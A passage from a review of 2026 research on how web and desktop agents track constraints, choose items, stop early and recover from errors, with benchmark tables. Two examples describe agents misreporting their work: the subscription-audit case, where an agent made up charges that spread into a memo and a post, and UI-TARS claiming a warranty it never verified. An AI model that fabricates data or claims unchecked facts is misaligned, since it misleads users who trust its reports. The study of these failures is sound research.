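Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of handling a change. Rewriting the instruction while leaving the browser as it was improved the quality of the agents' results and their efficiency, but resetting the browser made performance worse. With the first method, the boots agent's instruction would become "waterproof boots in size 43" instead of a request for size 42 with a correction many pages later, and the agent would keep its progress so far.

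Rewriting an agent's instructions may not be enough to override the conversation history. In one test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 also adapted well. It would be safer to rewrite the request and also tell the agent what has changed.

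### Do written rules help?

A simple remedy is to tell the agent in writing how to treat constraints. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) builds a collection of written advice, or "skills", by having GPT-5.4 analyse successful and failed runs. It removes or rewrites skills that do not help, and gives the agent the three most relevant to its task.

One of the WebShop skills, "Verify hard constraints before any option click", has the agent check the product type and price limit as soon as it opens a product page, and go back if either is wrong. Another has the agent reread the request before it clicks "Buy" instead of relying on its memory. The table shows the share of WebShop tasks in which the agent bought a product that met every requirement.

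| Model | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 72.0% |

These large gains come from the whole collection, which also includes advice on how to word a search. Without skills, GPT-4o averaged only 33.3 out of 100, even though it scored the full 100 on 27.2% of its tasks, so its failed tasks must have averaged about 8 points. A near miss earns much more partial credit than that, so many of the failed runs probably ended without a purchase. Some of the improvement must have come from finishing more tasks rather than from respecting more constraints.

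*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect more clearly. Its program checks an agent's last few steps for signs of failure. When it finds one, it gives the agent up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. One lesson is to "keep the original shopping constraints as hard filters" and not to buy a similar product because it is cheap.

With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, Sentry raised the average WebShop reward from 0.170 to 0.468 (out of 1). In 100 tasks, the agent made 79 purchases instead of 23, but only 14 met every requirement, up from 6. The share of purchases that were fully correct therefore fell from 26% to 18%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, that share fell from 25% to 13%.

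This does not show that Sentry makes agents careless, because the unassisted agent may have bought something only when the task was easy. But the reward is higher mostly because more agents finish their shopping, so it is weak evidence of whether the rule on hard filters works. The collection also contains lessons that encourage the agent to stop comparing and buy, which may counteract that rule. Neither study tests a rule about constraints on its own.

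The wording of a rule can matter as much as its content. *SkillForge* (2026) compares two versions of a WebShop rule about constraints that do not appear in a product's title. The successful version tells the agent to open the product information and verify each constraint. The other tells it to click on a "Description" or "Features" tab. WebShop has no "Description" tab, and the system soon discarded that version. For the boots, "confirm that the product is waterproof" is a better rule than "open the Description tab" because it still makes sense in a shop with a different layout.

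Showing the agent more rules can also lower its performance. Ji and colleagues compared two versions of Sentry with the same fixed collection of lessons. The average reward was 0.364 when the agent saw lessons only after a failure, and 0.296 when the whole collection was also permanently in its context. They explain that a lesson such as "broaden the query after repeated empty searches" applies only in that situation, so an agent that always sees it has to decide at every step whether it is relevant.

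The user's price limit applies to every pair of boots the agent considers, so it makes sense to keep the current request in the agent's context at every step and add advice about recovering from failures only when the agent needs it. The software could also record which constraints each pair has met, much as *STRUCTUREDAGENT* keeps a memory of candidates. The agent could then change subgoals without losing track of what it still has to check.

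## Why do agents choose the wrong option or finish at the wrong time?

An agent that keeps track of the user's whole request can still open the wrong product, rely on a product's title without reading its page, or miss the button it meant to click. A benchmark that checks only the final order gives all these runs the same score. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a set of test websites built to distinguish these errors.

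One WebStep task is to search a team chat for the word "watching", find the message from Finley Clark and react to it with a fire emoji. Chung and colleagues show three small agents failing this task in different ways. The first opened messages from two other people and never found the right one. The second found it but reacted with a tick. The third found it, added a thumbs-up, removed it and looped until time ran out.

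### Ten websites with a hidden record

WebStep's ten websites imitate real ones: mail, a calendar, team chat, a shop, food delivery, holiday accommodation, housing, a job network, a code repository and a site for programming questions. Each has 180 tasks, for 1,800 in all. A program behind each site tracks the agent's current page, its search and filter settings, and the facts it has been shown so far. When the agent clicks or types, the program updates this state and redraws the page from it. The log of a run is therefore a list of meaningful steps, such as "search for fiction, open product 39, add to basket", and nobody has to label screenshots afterwards.

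Every task has exactly one right answer. Many also have decoys, which Chung and colleagues call "hard negatives", though tasks that name the target outright have none. A decoy looks the same as the target in the list of results, for example with the same title, price and category, but differs in a detail that only its own page shows. In the boots example, two listings might both offer "waterproof boots, size 42, 110 euros", and only the product pages would show that one pair arrives on Friday and the other on Monday.

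### Finding the target and acting on it

Chung and colleagues tested six agents, each limited to 50 turns. Three are small models with seven or eight billion parameters: Microsoft's Fara, Alibaba's GUI-Owl and ByteDance's UI-TARS. The others are Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.5-122B, OpenAI's computer-use agent with GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An agent counts as having found the target if the last item page it opened before first committing was the right one. The success rate is then roughly a product of two parts:

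$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{target found}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{target found})$$

The two sides differ slightly because an agent can sometimes succeed without opening the target, for example by starring an email directly in the list.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Target found | Completed, if found | Relevant information seen before committing | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
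| Fara | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% | 19.7 |
| Claude's agent | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 14.3 |

Choosing the wrong item is the larger problem for all six agents. By these figures, the small agents had not found the target in 80% to 86% of their failures. For the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the share is about 61%, so more of their failures happen after they find the target.

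The three small agents have almost the same success rate, but they work differently. UI-TARS takes nearly twice as many actions as Fara. It finds the target more often than GUI-Owl, but completes the task less often after finding the target. Both differences from GUI-Owl are modest, and the completion rates cover different sets of tasks because each agent's rate includes only the tasks where it found the target.

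GUI-Owl completed similar shares of the tasks on two of the sites, 12.8% in the shop and 11.7% on the accommodation site, but its weaknesses differed. In the shop, it found the right product in only 13.3% of tasks, but completed 95.8% of the tasks in which it did. On the accommodation site, it found the right listing in 47.8% of tasks but completed only 24.4% of those. Practice at comparing products might greatly improve its results in the shop, but on the accommodation site it mostly needs to get better at booking.

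The narrow lead of Claude's agent over OpenAI's is harder to interpret. Claude's agent received a list of the page's clickable elements with each screenshot, while the other five agents received only the screenshot. The list probably made its clicks more reliable, regardless of the model's ability.

Chung and colleagues also score the final step leniently, counting a run as a success if the agent reached the right item with enough information but never took the last action. This is reasonable because Microsoft trained Fara to stop before entering personal or payment details. In one task, Fara found the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool and stopped at the "Confirm and pay" page. But the rule also counts runs in which the agent failed to notice that one click remained, so the success rates include some runs that ended too early.

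Chung and colleagues also check whether each agent uses the kinds of action that the shortest correct route requires. On the programming site, Claude's agent navigated (for example, by turning pages or going back) 30 percentage points more often than OpenAI's, but opened item pages 6.7 points less often. The researchers suggest training each agent on the kind of action it neglects. That may be premature, because OpenAI's agent completed slightly more of the site's tasks (79.4% against 77.8%). If it neglected navigation, this did little harm, perhaps because it reached the same pages in other ways.

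### Where a failed run leaves a successful one

To find out where a run goes wrong, Chung and colleagues compare it with a successful run of the same task. They look for the last state that the two runs share, then compare the next action in each. This works because the websites are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. There are three ways for the runs to diverge:

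| Divergence | Next action in the successful run | Next action in the failed run | With the boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch | Any action except committing | A different one, also not committing | From the results, one agent opens the right pair and the other opens a decoy |
| Delayed commit | Commits | Does something else | Both have confirmed a suitable pair, but one goes back to the results |
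| Premature commit | Does something else | Commits | One agent checks the delivery date and the other orders without it |

When a failed run took a wrong branch, the first step that differed was most often opening an item page, which began 33% to 79% of wrong branches, depending on the agent. Fara and UI-TARS began 30% of theirs with a new search, and GUI-Owl began 31% with a filter.

Opening a decoy can be reasonable, because an agent rules it out by reading its page. The benchmark's own model solutions open up to two decoys before the target. The alignment may also place the divergence too early. The recorded state includes every fact the agent has seen, so an agent that opens a decoy and goes back is in a slightly different state than before. If the comparison uses the full state, it will place the divergence at this harmless detour, even if the choice that caused the failure came ten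 steps later.

When the agents committed late, they used the extra steps differently. GUI-Owl and Fara used 48% of them for navigation. OpenAI's agent used 64% to open items and 32% to search, which looks more like excessive checking than being lost.

For premature commits, Chung and colleagues looked at which actions the successful run still took and the failed run skipped. The skipped action was most often opening an item or navigating. Among the small agents, it was a search in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The stronger agents nearly always realised that they had to look for something, but sometimes stopped before they had read enough. All these percentages are shares within one type of divergence, so they can't be used to rank the three types by frequency.

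Committing early saves little work. Suppose four pairs of boots look identical in the list and only one arrives by Friday. An agent that opens one at random and buys it without reading the delivery date is right 25% of the time. An agent that reads each page until it finds the right pair is always right and opens an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 pages. The first agent saves an average of 1.5 page visits, or three clicks if each extra visit means going back and opening another product.

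When an agent should stop also depends on the request. UI-TARS had to find a camping product weighing 0.3 pounds. The first result it opened, a sleeping bag, weighed exactly that, but the agent checked the other two results before adding the sleeping bag to the basket. Chung and colleagues present this as a good example of thoroughness. However, the request implied that only one product would match, so the extra checks were unnecessary. They would have been essential if the user had asked for the lightest product. The boots request contains no superlative like "lightest", so an agent that has confirmed all four conditions for one pair should order it.

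### How difficulty widens the gap

The next table shows how often each agent found the target, first by the number of decoys and then by where the deciding information was. The last row, which is calculated rather than taken from WebStep, shows how often an agent would be right if it always reached the group of lookalikes and then chose one at random.

| Agent | One decoy | Two decoys | Three decoys | List shows enough | Item pages needed |
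|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's agent | 98.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 95.1% | 88.3% |
| OpenAI's agent | 93.6% | 87.9% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.2% | 65.2% | 51.4% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| Fara | 64.1% | 41.9% | 32.8% | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| GUI-Owl | 43.6% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 35.2% |
| UI-TARS | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.3% | 61.7% | 44.2% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% | 25% | – | – |

Claude's agent's lead over Qwen3.5 grew from about 21 points with one decoy to 38 with three, and its lead over Fara grew from 35 to 57. Its lead over GUI-Owl grew by only two or three points, because GUI-Owl was already far behind with one decoy.

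With three decoys, the small agents did not do much better than random choice. In some runs they never reach the lookalikes, which the random row doesn't account for, so they probably do compare the items in some of the others. But the results are poor for a task that an agent can solve by reading a few pages.

Even when the list showed everything the agent needed, the small agents found the target about 60% of the time, while Claude's agent found it 95% of the time. Chung and colleagues describe the agents as relatively similar on easy tasks, which understates this gap.

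The number of decoys predicts difficulty better than the length of the shortest solution. Claude's agent found the target in 85% of six-step tasks and 95% of nine-step tasks. Qwen3.5 did better on three-step tasks (83%) than on one-step tasks (72%). A short task that depends on a single detail can be harder than a long one made up of easy steps, such as filling in a form.

### Three causes of a wrong click

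Suppose the boots agent puts a water-repellent pair in the basket, even though a waterproof pair was next to it in the list. That click could have any of three causes.

An agent may choose the wrong option because its subgoal is wrong. For example, if the user asked for waterproof boots but the agent's plan dropped "waterproof", the subgoal might be "put the cheapest boots in size 42 in the basket". Reading or clicking more carefully would not prevent that mistake.

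The agent may instead have had the right subgoal, "find a waterproof pair in size 42", but gathered too little evidence. It saw "all-weather boots" in the list and never opened the page that described them as "water-repellent". UI-TARS made this mistake when asked to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the first plausible dress and added it to the basket without scrolling down to the specifications, although it stated in its reasoning that the dress had the warranty.

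Finally, the agent may have read the waterproof pair's page and chosen that pair, but clicked the button for the pair beside it, which is a grounding error. Fara found the right answer on the programming site, but clicked on a block of code instead of the upvote button. In another task, it found the right code repository but missed the star button.

We can usually tell these three causes apart by reading the agent's log. In the first case, the stated subgoal lacks a constraint. In the second, the agent never opens the page with the deciding fact. In the third, the agent names one item in its reasoning but clicks another, though this sign is reliable only if the reasoning reflects what the agent was trying to do.

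A grounding error, such as clicking the wrong element, can also lead to a failure to find the target. In one task, Fara had to search for "api", filter the results by the language TypeScript, and star the repository with the most forks (copies made by other users). It clicked a "TypeScript" label in one repository's listing instead of the filter option, so the filter stayed off. Fara still sorted the repositories and starred the top one. WebStep counts this as a failure to find the target, so some failures in that category are grounding errors.

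In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such errors are. They counted a grounding error only if the agent named the correct target in its reasoning and then missed it when acting. The agent was GPT-5.4-mini, working from screenshots. An LLM judge labelled its runs and could give one run several labels. The judge found grounding errors in 70% of web tasks and 27.5% of desktop tasks. On the desktop, it found that the agent misunderstood the task, the next step or its own progress in 82.6% of cases.

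Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the many small, closely packed targets on web pages. This is plausible, but the web sample contained only 50 tasks, and this small model completed 2% of them. The figure is weak evidence about stronger models, or about agents that select an element by its number. Those agents can't miss a target by a few pixels, though they can still give the wrong number.

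Grounding errors may also be easier to repair than the other two kinds. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), desktop agents took over runs that already contained a mistake. They recovered from low-level execution errors much more often than from errors in planning or in judging progress. An agent that misses a button can see that nothing happened, but one that believes a false claim about the boots may see nothing wrong with the page.

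### Answers from incomplete evidence

In WebStep, one page usually contains enough information to make the choice. In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated questions that require information from at least two pages of real websites. One question asks for the total price of two models of football boots and which has the higher customer rating. An agent has to visit both product pages, add the prices of $110 and $130, and compare the ratings of 4.5 and 4.7. People answered 85% of the questions correctly. The two agents tested, both running on the older model GPT-4o, often answered less than 20% to 30% correctly.

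Huang and colleagues then examined 100 failed runs, some of which had more than one fault:

- In 90%, the agent didn't reach all the pages it needed. It misread what a link was for, for example by clicking one that looked similar but was irrelevant, or it got caught in a loop.
- In 40%, it stopped early and answered from partial evidence, especially when the question asked for a sum or a comparison.
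- In 40%, it relied too heavily on the website's search box instead of following links.

The first two groups must overlap by at least 30 runs, so at least three-quarters of the agents that stopped early had also missed a page. For most of them, a rule such as "check your answer again" would not be enough unless it also made them list the pages left to visit. The football-boots agent should be able to cite two prices and two ratings before it answers.

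Some of the 100 runs may not have been real failures. Human annotators confirmed only 87% of a sample of GTA's reference answers, so the benchmark has probably marked some correct answers as wrong. *GTA* also covers only questions, so it doesn't show how often agents place an order too early.

Searching can finish a task quickly or fail, depending on the search term. In one of WebStep's mail tasks, UI-TARS searched for the keyword from the request, then found and starred the email in three steps. OpenAI's agent searched for the sender instead and took 14 steps. When UI-TARS had to find a work of fiction with "Leather" as its material, it typed "Leather" into the shop's search box twice and made no further progress. The reference solution searches for "fiction" and opens the product. Similarly, if a search for "boots Friday delivery" finds nothing, the shop's search may not cover delivery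 dates, and the agent should search for boots and check the delivery dates on their pages.

The two agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* also gave incomplete answers. When a task required several items of information, they more often gave only a small part of them than most of them.

### How newer agents finish

The models in WebStep and *GTA* are no longer the best available. Kerboua and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol each completed 62.3% of the 300 tasks in WebArena-Pro, which uses 20 self-hosted applications. Kimi 3.1 Pro, an open model, completed about 60%. These models ran inside programming software with browser tools added.

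Kerboua and colleagues tested five such combinations of model and software. Only 92 of their 633 failed runs (14.5%) reached the limit of 50 steps, so when these agents failed, they had usually ended the run themselves. The share that reached the limit was 3.5% for Opus 5.5 and 8.0% for GPT 6.1 Sol. With a simpler step-by-step agent and mostly older or smaller models, it was 52.2%. The software differs as well as the models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the newer models.

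Kerboua and colleagues warn that a short run does not prove that the agent stopped too early. Some short runs ended because the agent asked for clarification or openly refused the task, and others may have ended with a wrong choice. In 59.2% of the failures, the agent had met at least one of the task's criteria.

The examples include mistakes of both choice and timing. In the simpler software, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to email a customer called Leon Green but sent the message to the wrong address. Two of Google's Gemma 4 models opened a page showing the closing date and status of a sales deal, which was all they needed, but ended the task without sending an answer. Kimi 3.1 Pro didn't finish a task that involved three applications. It gathered the order and contact details and filled in a sales order, but ran out of steps with the order still marked "Not Saved".

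## Do agents go back after a wrong turn?

Suppose the boots agent has put a pair in size 41 in the basket by mistake. It can carry on, perhaps by adding size 42 as well, or restart the task. It can also return to the last good state, with the product page open and the basket empty, and choose the right size. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for desktop agents. If the agent carries on, the wrong pair may end up in the order. If it restarts, it loses the work it did correctly. Returning keeps that work, but the agent must reverse everything the mistake changed, since rewriting the plan alone would leave size 41 in the basket.

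Going back to an earlier step beats starting over when the return works perfectly. Bang and colleagues took 83 desktop tasks that EvoCUA-32B, an open model, had failed, and gave it five more attempts at each. Some attempts began from scratch. Others began one step before the error, at a random earlier step, or at a step that another model had chosen. All three kinds of return led to more successes than restarting, especially in the first few attempts. However, the software returned the agent to the earlier step by resetting the computer and repeating the recorded actions, and a web agent can't reset a real shop's website.

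### Why the back button does not always undo an action

Pressing the back button normally doesn't remove the boots from the basket, because the shop stores the basket on its server. It can also undo too much if a filter changes the list without changing the page's address, because the browser may then skip the unfiltered list and leave the results altogether.

The back button does nothing when the last click opened a new tab, because that tab has no earlier page. *SynWeaver* (2026), a system that generates training tasks and runs for web agents, can therefore also go back by closing the new page. To test whether two pages are in the same state, it compares their addresses and then their accessibility trees. It removes all digits before comparing the rows of the trees, so a changed clock doesn't count as a difference. But "Basket (0)" and "Basket (1)" would also match, so the test could miss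 a change in the number of items in the basket, which is the change that matters in the boots example.

### Testing whether the agent really got back

Bang and colleagues built a stricter test, called ReTrace. They used OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Only 13% of the tasks in the first and 21% in the second are web tasks. The test has four steps:

1. Record a successful run, and keep it only if the same actions succeed again in three replays.
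2. Replay the run up to a chosen point, the target state, then have the same model deliberately do something unrelated to the task. In the short version of the test, this is normally one action.
3. Let the agent act for a limited number of steps.
4. Replay the remaining actions of the successful run from wherever the agent has ended up.

The agent has recovered if these actions complete the task and the screen at the end of step 3 nearly matches the target. In simplified notation:

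$$\text{recovered} = \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(\hat{s};\, a_k, \ldots, a_T) = 1\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{o} \approx o_k\big]$$

Here *k* is the target step, *ŝ* is the state the agent reached, and *a*<sub>k</sub> to *a*<sub>T</sub> are the remaining actions. Φ is the benchmark's own check for success, *ô* is the screen the agent reached, and *o*<sub>k</sub> is the target screen. Each 𝟙 equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

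The replay can reveal changes that don't show on the screen. A product page may look the same whether or not size 41 is in the basket. If it is, and the remaining actions are "add size 42" and "check out", the replay will order two pairs.

To validate the test, Bang and colleagues asked people to judge cases in which ReTrace disagreed with one of two simpler methods. The judges sided with ReTrace 63% of the time when the other method was comparing screenshots alone, but only 54% of the time when it was asking GPT-5.4. With 50 cases per comparison, the second result is close to a tie.

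### Left alone, or told to return

In one condition, the agent continued its task without any instruction to recover. The table shows how often it restored the target state on OSWorld at each step limit.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
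| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to return, and that more steps do not help. The low rates in the first column support this. But the rates probably decline across the table because an agent that closes the wrong window and continues its task soon moves past the target state. ReTrace counts that as a failure to return, even if the agent is about to finish the task.

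In the other condition, the agent received an explicit instruction to return and a labelled screenshot of the target state, so it didn't have to notice the error or decide how far back to go. Recovery rose by 17.86 percentage points on average across the two benchmarks, but the gain can't be credited to the instruction alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained most, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained least. The developers of the last two had trained them extensively on examples that only move forward towards completing a task, and Bang and colleagues suggest that this weakened their ability to go back. That is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways. EvoCUA's weakness also depends on the test environment. With explicit instructions and various model settings, it recovered in 0% to 4% of the short OSWorld cases, but in 14% to 20% of those on Windows.

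### Does returning help to finish the task?

Bang and colleagues then added recovery to full OSWorld runs. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, monitored the runs for errors and chose the step to return to. The agent's own model had up to ten steps to get back there before the agent resumed the task. The table shows the average of two runs, with the spread between them.

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery | Change |
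|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 | +2.80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 | −1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 | −3.33 |

The pattern fits the idea that recovery helps models that are good at it and harms the others. But every change is about the size of the spread in one of the two columns it compares, or smaller, so two runs are too few to establish the pattern.

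The best evidence of a benefit comes from a separate experiment with three runs of Qwen3.5-9B. Its success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when the recovery prompt included the history up to the target state but not the steps after it. Three other versions of the prompt raised it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat less certain than it looks because it is the best of four results, chosen after the fact.

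An agent that only partly returns to an earlier state can end up worse off. In one example, an agent changing a document's font was supposed to return to an open list of fonts, but a terminal window covered the screen instead. The agent still scrolled down to look for Times New Roman, as if the list were there.

### Errors that agents make themselves

The errors in ReTrace are deliberate and easy to spot, since the prompt asks for a completely different screen. Agents' own errors are often harder to see. In the takeover tests by Bu and colleagues, which used real mistakes, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. For GPT 5.1, success fell from 23.4% to 11.2%. Bu and colleagues think this is likely because the environment has drifted further from the goal and the history contains more misleading steps.

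In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this test to 25 steps and to tasks that span several desktop applications. They collected 619 failed runs by six models and had people find the earliest uncorrected mistake in each. Each model then took over its own runs, with only the 20 most recent screenshots visible.

In one example, an agent auditing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up charges instead. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. Correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent could find the true figures only by going back to the payment records. Hu and colleagues call such superficial corrections "symptom patching".

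They tested each case with no hint, with a warning that an error existed, and with the error's location and type. The next table covers the 1,539 cases where the error was in a different application from the one on screen.

| What the agent is told | Returns to the application with the error | Recovers, if it returns | Recovers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 10.2% | about 3% |
| An error exists | 39% | 13.0% | about 5% |
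| Where it is and what kind | 93% | 9.7% | 9% |

Every run that recovered had returned to the application where the error arose, but about nine in ten runs that returned still failed. Recovery rates are low partly because most of the cases came from three open models that seldom complete such tasks even from a clean start. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 together recovered in 18% of all their cases without a hint, 24% with a warning and 37% when told where the error was.

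Execution errors were the easiest to repair, as in the tests by Bu and colleagues. When the models took over immediately and without hints, 33 of their 48 recoveries were from execution errors such as misplaced clicks. They never recovered from a planning error without a hint. When told where the error was, they made 23 more recoveries than with the warning alone, 19 of them from planning errors.

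After 25 steps, when the screenshot of the mistake was no longer visible, no model recovered without a hint. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to the missing screenshot. For the weaker models, however, recovery was already near zero. For Opus 4.8, the published percentages imply that it recovered in two of 11 cases at 20 steps and in none of only seven at 25 steps. If its chance of recovery had stayed at 18%, it would still have failed all seven about a quarter of the time. The result fits either a sudden collapse or a gradual decline.

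Hu and colleagues also provide a better test of the claim about forward-only training. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on different examples. Training on successful runs from a clean start raised the ordinary success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left the recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on successful recoveries raised the two rates to 24.5% and 10.3%, though the model still never recovered from a mistake made 20 or more steps earlier. Forward-only examples therefore did not teach the model to recover, but the test can't show whether they make recovery worse, because the recovery rate was already near zero.

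### Do people go back more often than web agents?

*Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how often three agents on WebArena backtrack with how often people do. SteP, an agent with hand-written strategies, backtracked in 8.0% of its runs, WebArena's own agent in 11.0%, and AgentOccam-J, a version of AgentOccam, in 15.8%. The figure for people is 30–50%.

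That comparison is much weaker than it looks, partly because the people were not doing WebArena tasks. For the agents, the percentage is the share of runs with at least one "go back" or "goto" action ("goto" opens a given address). For people, Mo and colleagues cite two studies of everyday browsing but don't explain how they derived the range. Cockburn and McKenzie (2001), in *What Do Web Users Do?*, analysed four months of Netscape browser logs. White and Drucker (2007), in *Investigating Behavioral Variability in Web Search*, logged the pages that 2,527 volunteers visited over five months and studied what they did after using a search engine.

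Older browsing studies often reported the back button's share of all actions, not the share of tasks in which people used it. Counted by action, "go back" and "goto" together make up only 1.5% to 4.6% of what the three agents did. If the human range is also a share of actions, the gap is far larger than it appears in the paper's table. But people also browse differently now, opening pages in separate tabs and using many websites as applications.

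A smaller problem with the agents' figures is that they leave out returns made by clicking a link, such as the shop's logo. Mo and colleagues checked the first 100 tasks for such clicks, using three annotators. Including them raised the rate from 16% to 22% for AgentOccam-J and from 5% to 6% for SteP.

Mo and colleagues designed their own agent, HintNavigator, to go back more often. One component keeps the facts found so far, and another reads the record of past actions and writes a hint for the next step. In one task, the agent had to count the reviews containing the word "decent". It looked under "Reports", which showed only part of the information. Following the hints, it then went to the homepage and on to "Marketing", where it found all the reviews.

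With every agent running on the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, the results were:

| Agent | Runs with backtracking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLab, a simple step-by-step agent | 6.9% | 16.0% |
| HintNavigator with facts only | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| AgentOccam-J | 24.8% | 28.6% |
| HintNavigator with hints only | 37.0% | 30.1% |
| HintNavigator with facts and the raw action record | 39.0% | 28.5% |
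| HintNavigator with facts and hints | 40.8% | 36.5% |

An agent can backtrack much more often without succeeding much more often. Adding the raw action record to the facts raised the backtracking rate from 12.8% to 39.0%, but raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. Replacing that record with hints raised the success rate by another eight points and barely changed the backtracking rate. The hints probably helped by showing the agent where to go next.

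A high backtracking rate can also mean that an agent makes more mistakes. AgentOccam-J went back more often with Qwen2.5-72B than with GPT-4 Turbo (24.8% versus 15.8%) but completed far fewer tasks (28.6% versus 45.7%). The back loops that Tang and colleagues found would also raise the rate without helping the user.

### Letting the agent choose where to return

Some systems build backtracking into the software around the model. In *BEAP-Agent* (2026), a desktop system, 35.8% of tasks triggered backtracking. Backtracking reached a valid state in 65.5% of attempts and took 2.72 steps on average. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) reports a recovery rate of 76.7% over 1,118 attempts. These rates are far higher than those in ReTrace, but the criteria are easier to meet. To count as a recovery, the web-testing system only has to continue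 successfully after going back, while ReTrace requires a close match to the earlier screen and a successful replay.

*WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model decide both whether to go back and where to go. After each action, the model receives a "critique" prompt and decides whether to continue or roll back. If it chooses to roll back, it picks from a list of earlier states in a second prompt. The software then loads the web address recorded for that step and removes the later steps from the trajectory. An agent viewing its fifth pair of boots can thus return to the original search in one move instead of pressing "back" repeatedly.

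Cutting the history removes misleading steps, which may help with the problem Bu and colleagues describe. But it could also remove the record of what failed, so the boots agent may reopen pairs it has already rejected unless it keeps a separate note of them.

Zhang and colleagues compare this method with two others. A one-way agent can go back only by using the ordinary action that returns it one page. A best-first agent scores the states it has reached and moves to the highest-scoring one. A "switch" in the table below is a jump to another state, and the one-way agent makes none by definition.

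| Model and tasks | One-way: success | Best-first: success | Rollback: success | Best-first: switches | Rollback: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
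| GPT-4o, 100 tasks from both | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% | 7.0 | 3.5 |

WebVoyager, like Mind2Web-Live, uses live websites, and GPT-4o judged the results. Rollback had the highest success rate in every comparison, beating the better alternative by two to five percentage points. Some of these leads are within the variation between repeated runs. For example, Qwen's success rate with rollback on WebVoyager varied by about four points, almost twice its lead. Rollback's consistent lead across models is therefore better evidence than any single result.

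Zhang and colleagues argue that best-first search jumps between pages too often because a page on the right path may not look promising yet. Suppose the boots agent opens a category called "Outdoor", which shows only jackets and a link to "Footwear". If a list of ordinary boots elsewhere on the site scores higher, the agent jumps there before trying the link. The rollback agent leaves a page only if the critique detects that something has gone wrong.

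The results fit this argument. Best-first search made 1.4 to 2 times as many switches as rollback, and with GPT-4o it completed fewer tasks than the agent that never jumped. But with both models, its partial scores on Mind2Web-Live were slightly higher than rollback's. It seems to have made some progress on more tasks while finishing fewer.

Rollback appears to help mainly by reducing the time an agent spends stuck. Zhang and colleagues found that one-way agents struggled in 19% of cases, wasting several steps before they restarted or repeatedly went back, compared with 7% for rollback agents. With a limit of eight steps, the three methods performed about equally well. Rollback's advantage appeared when agents had enough steps left after going back.

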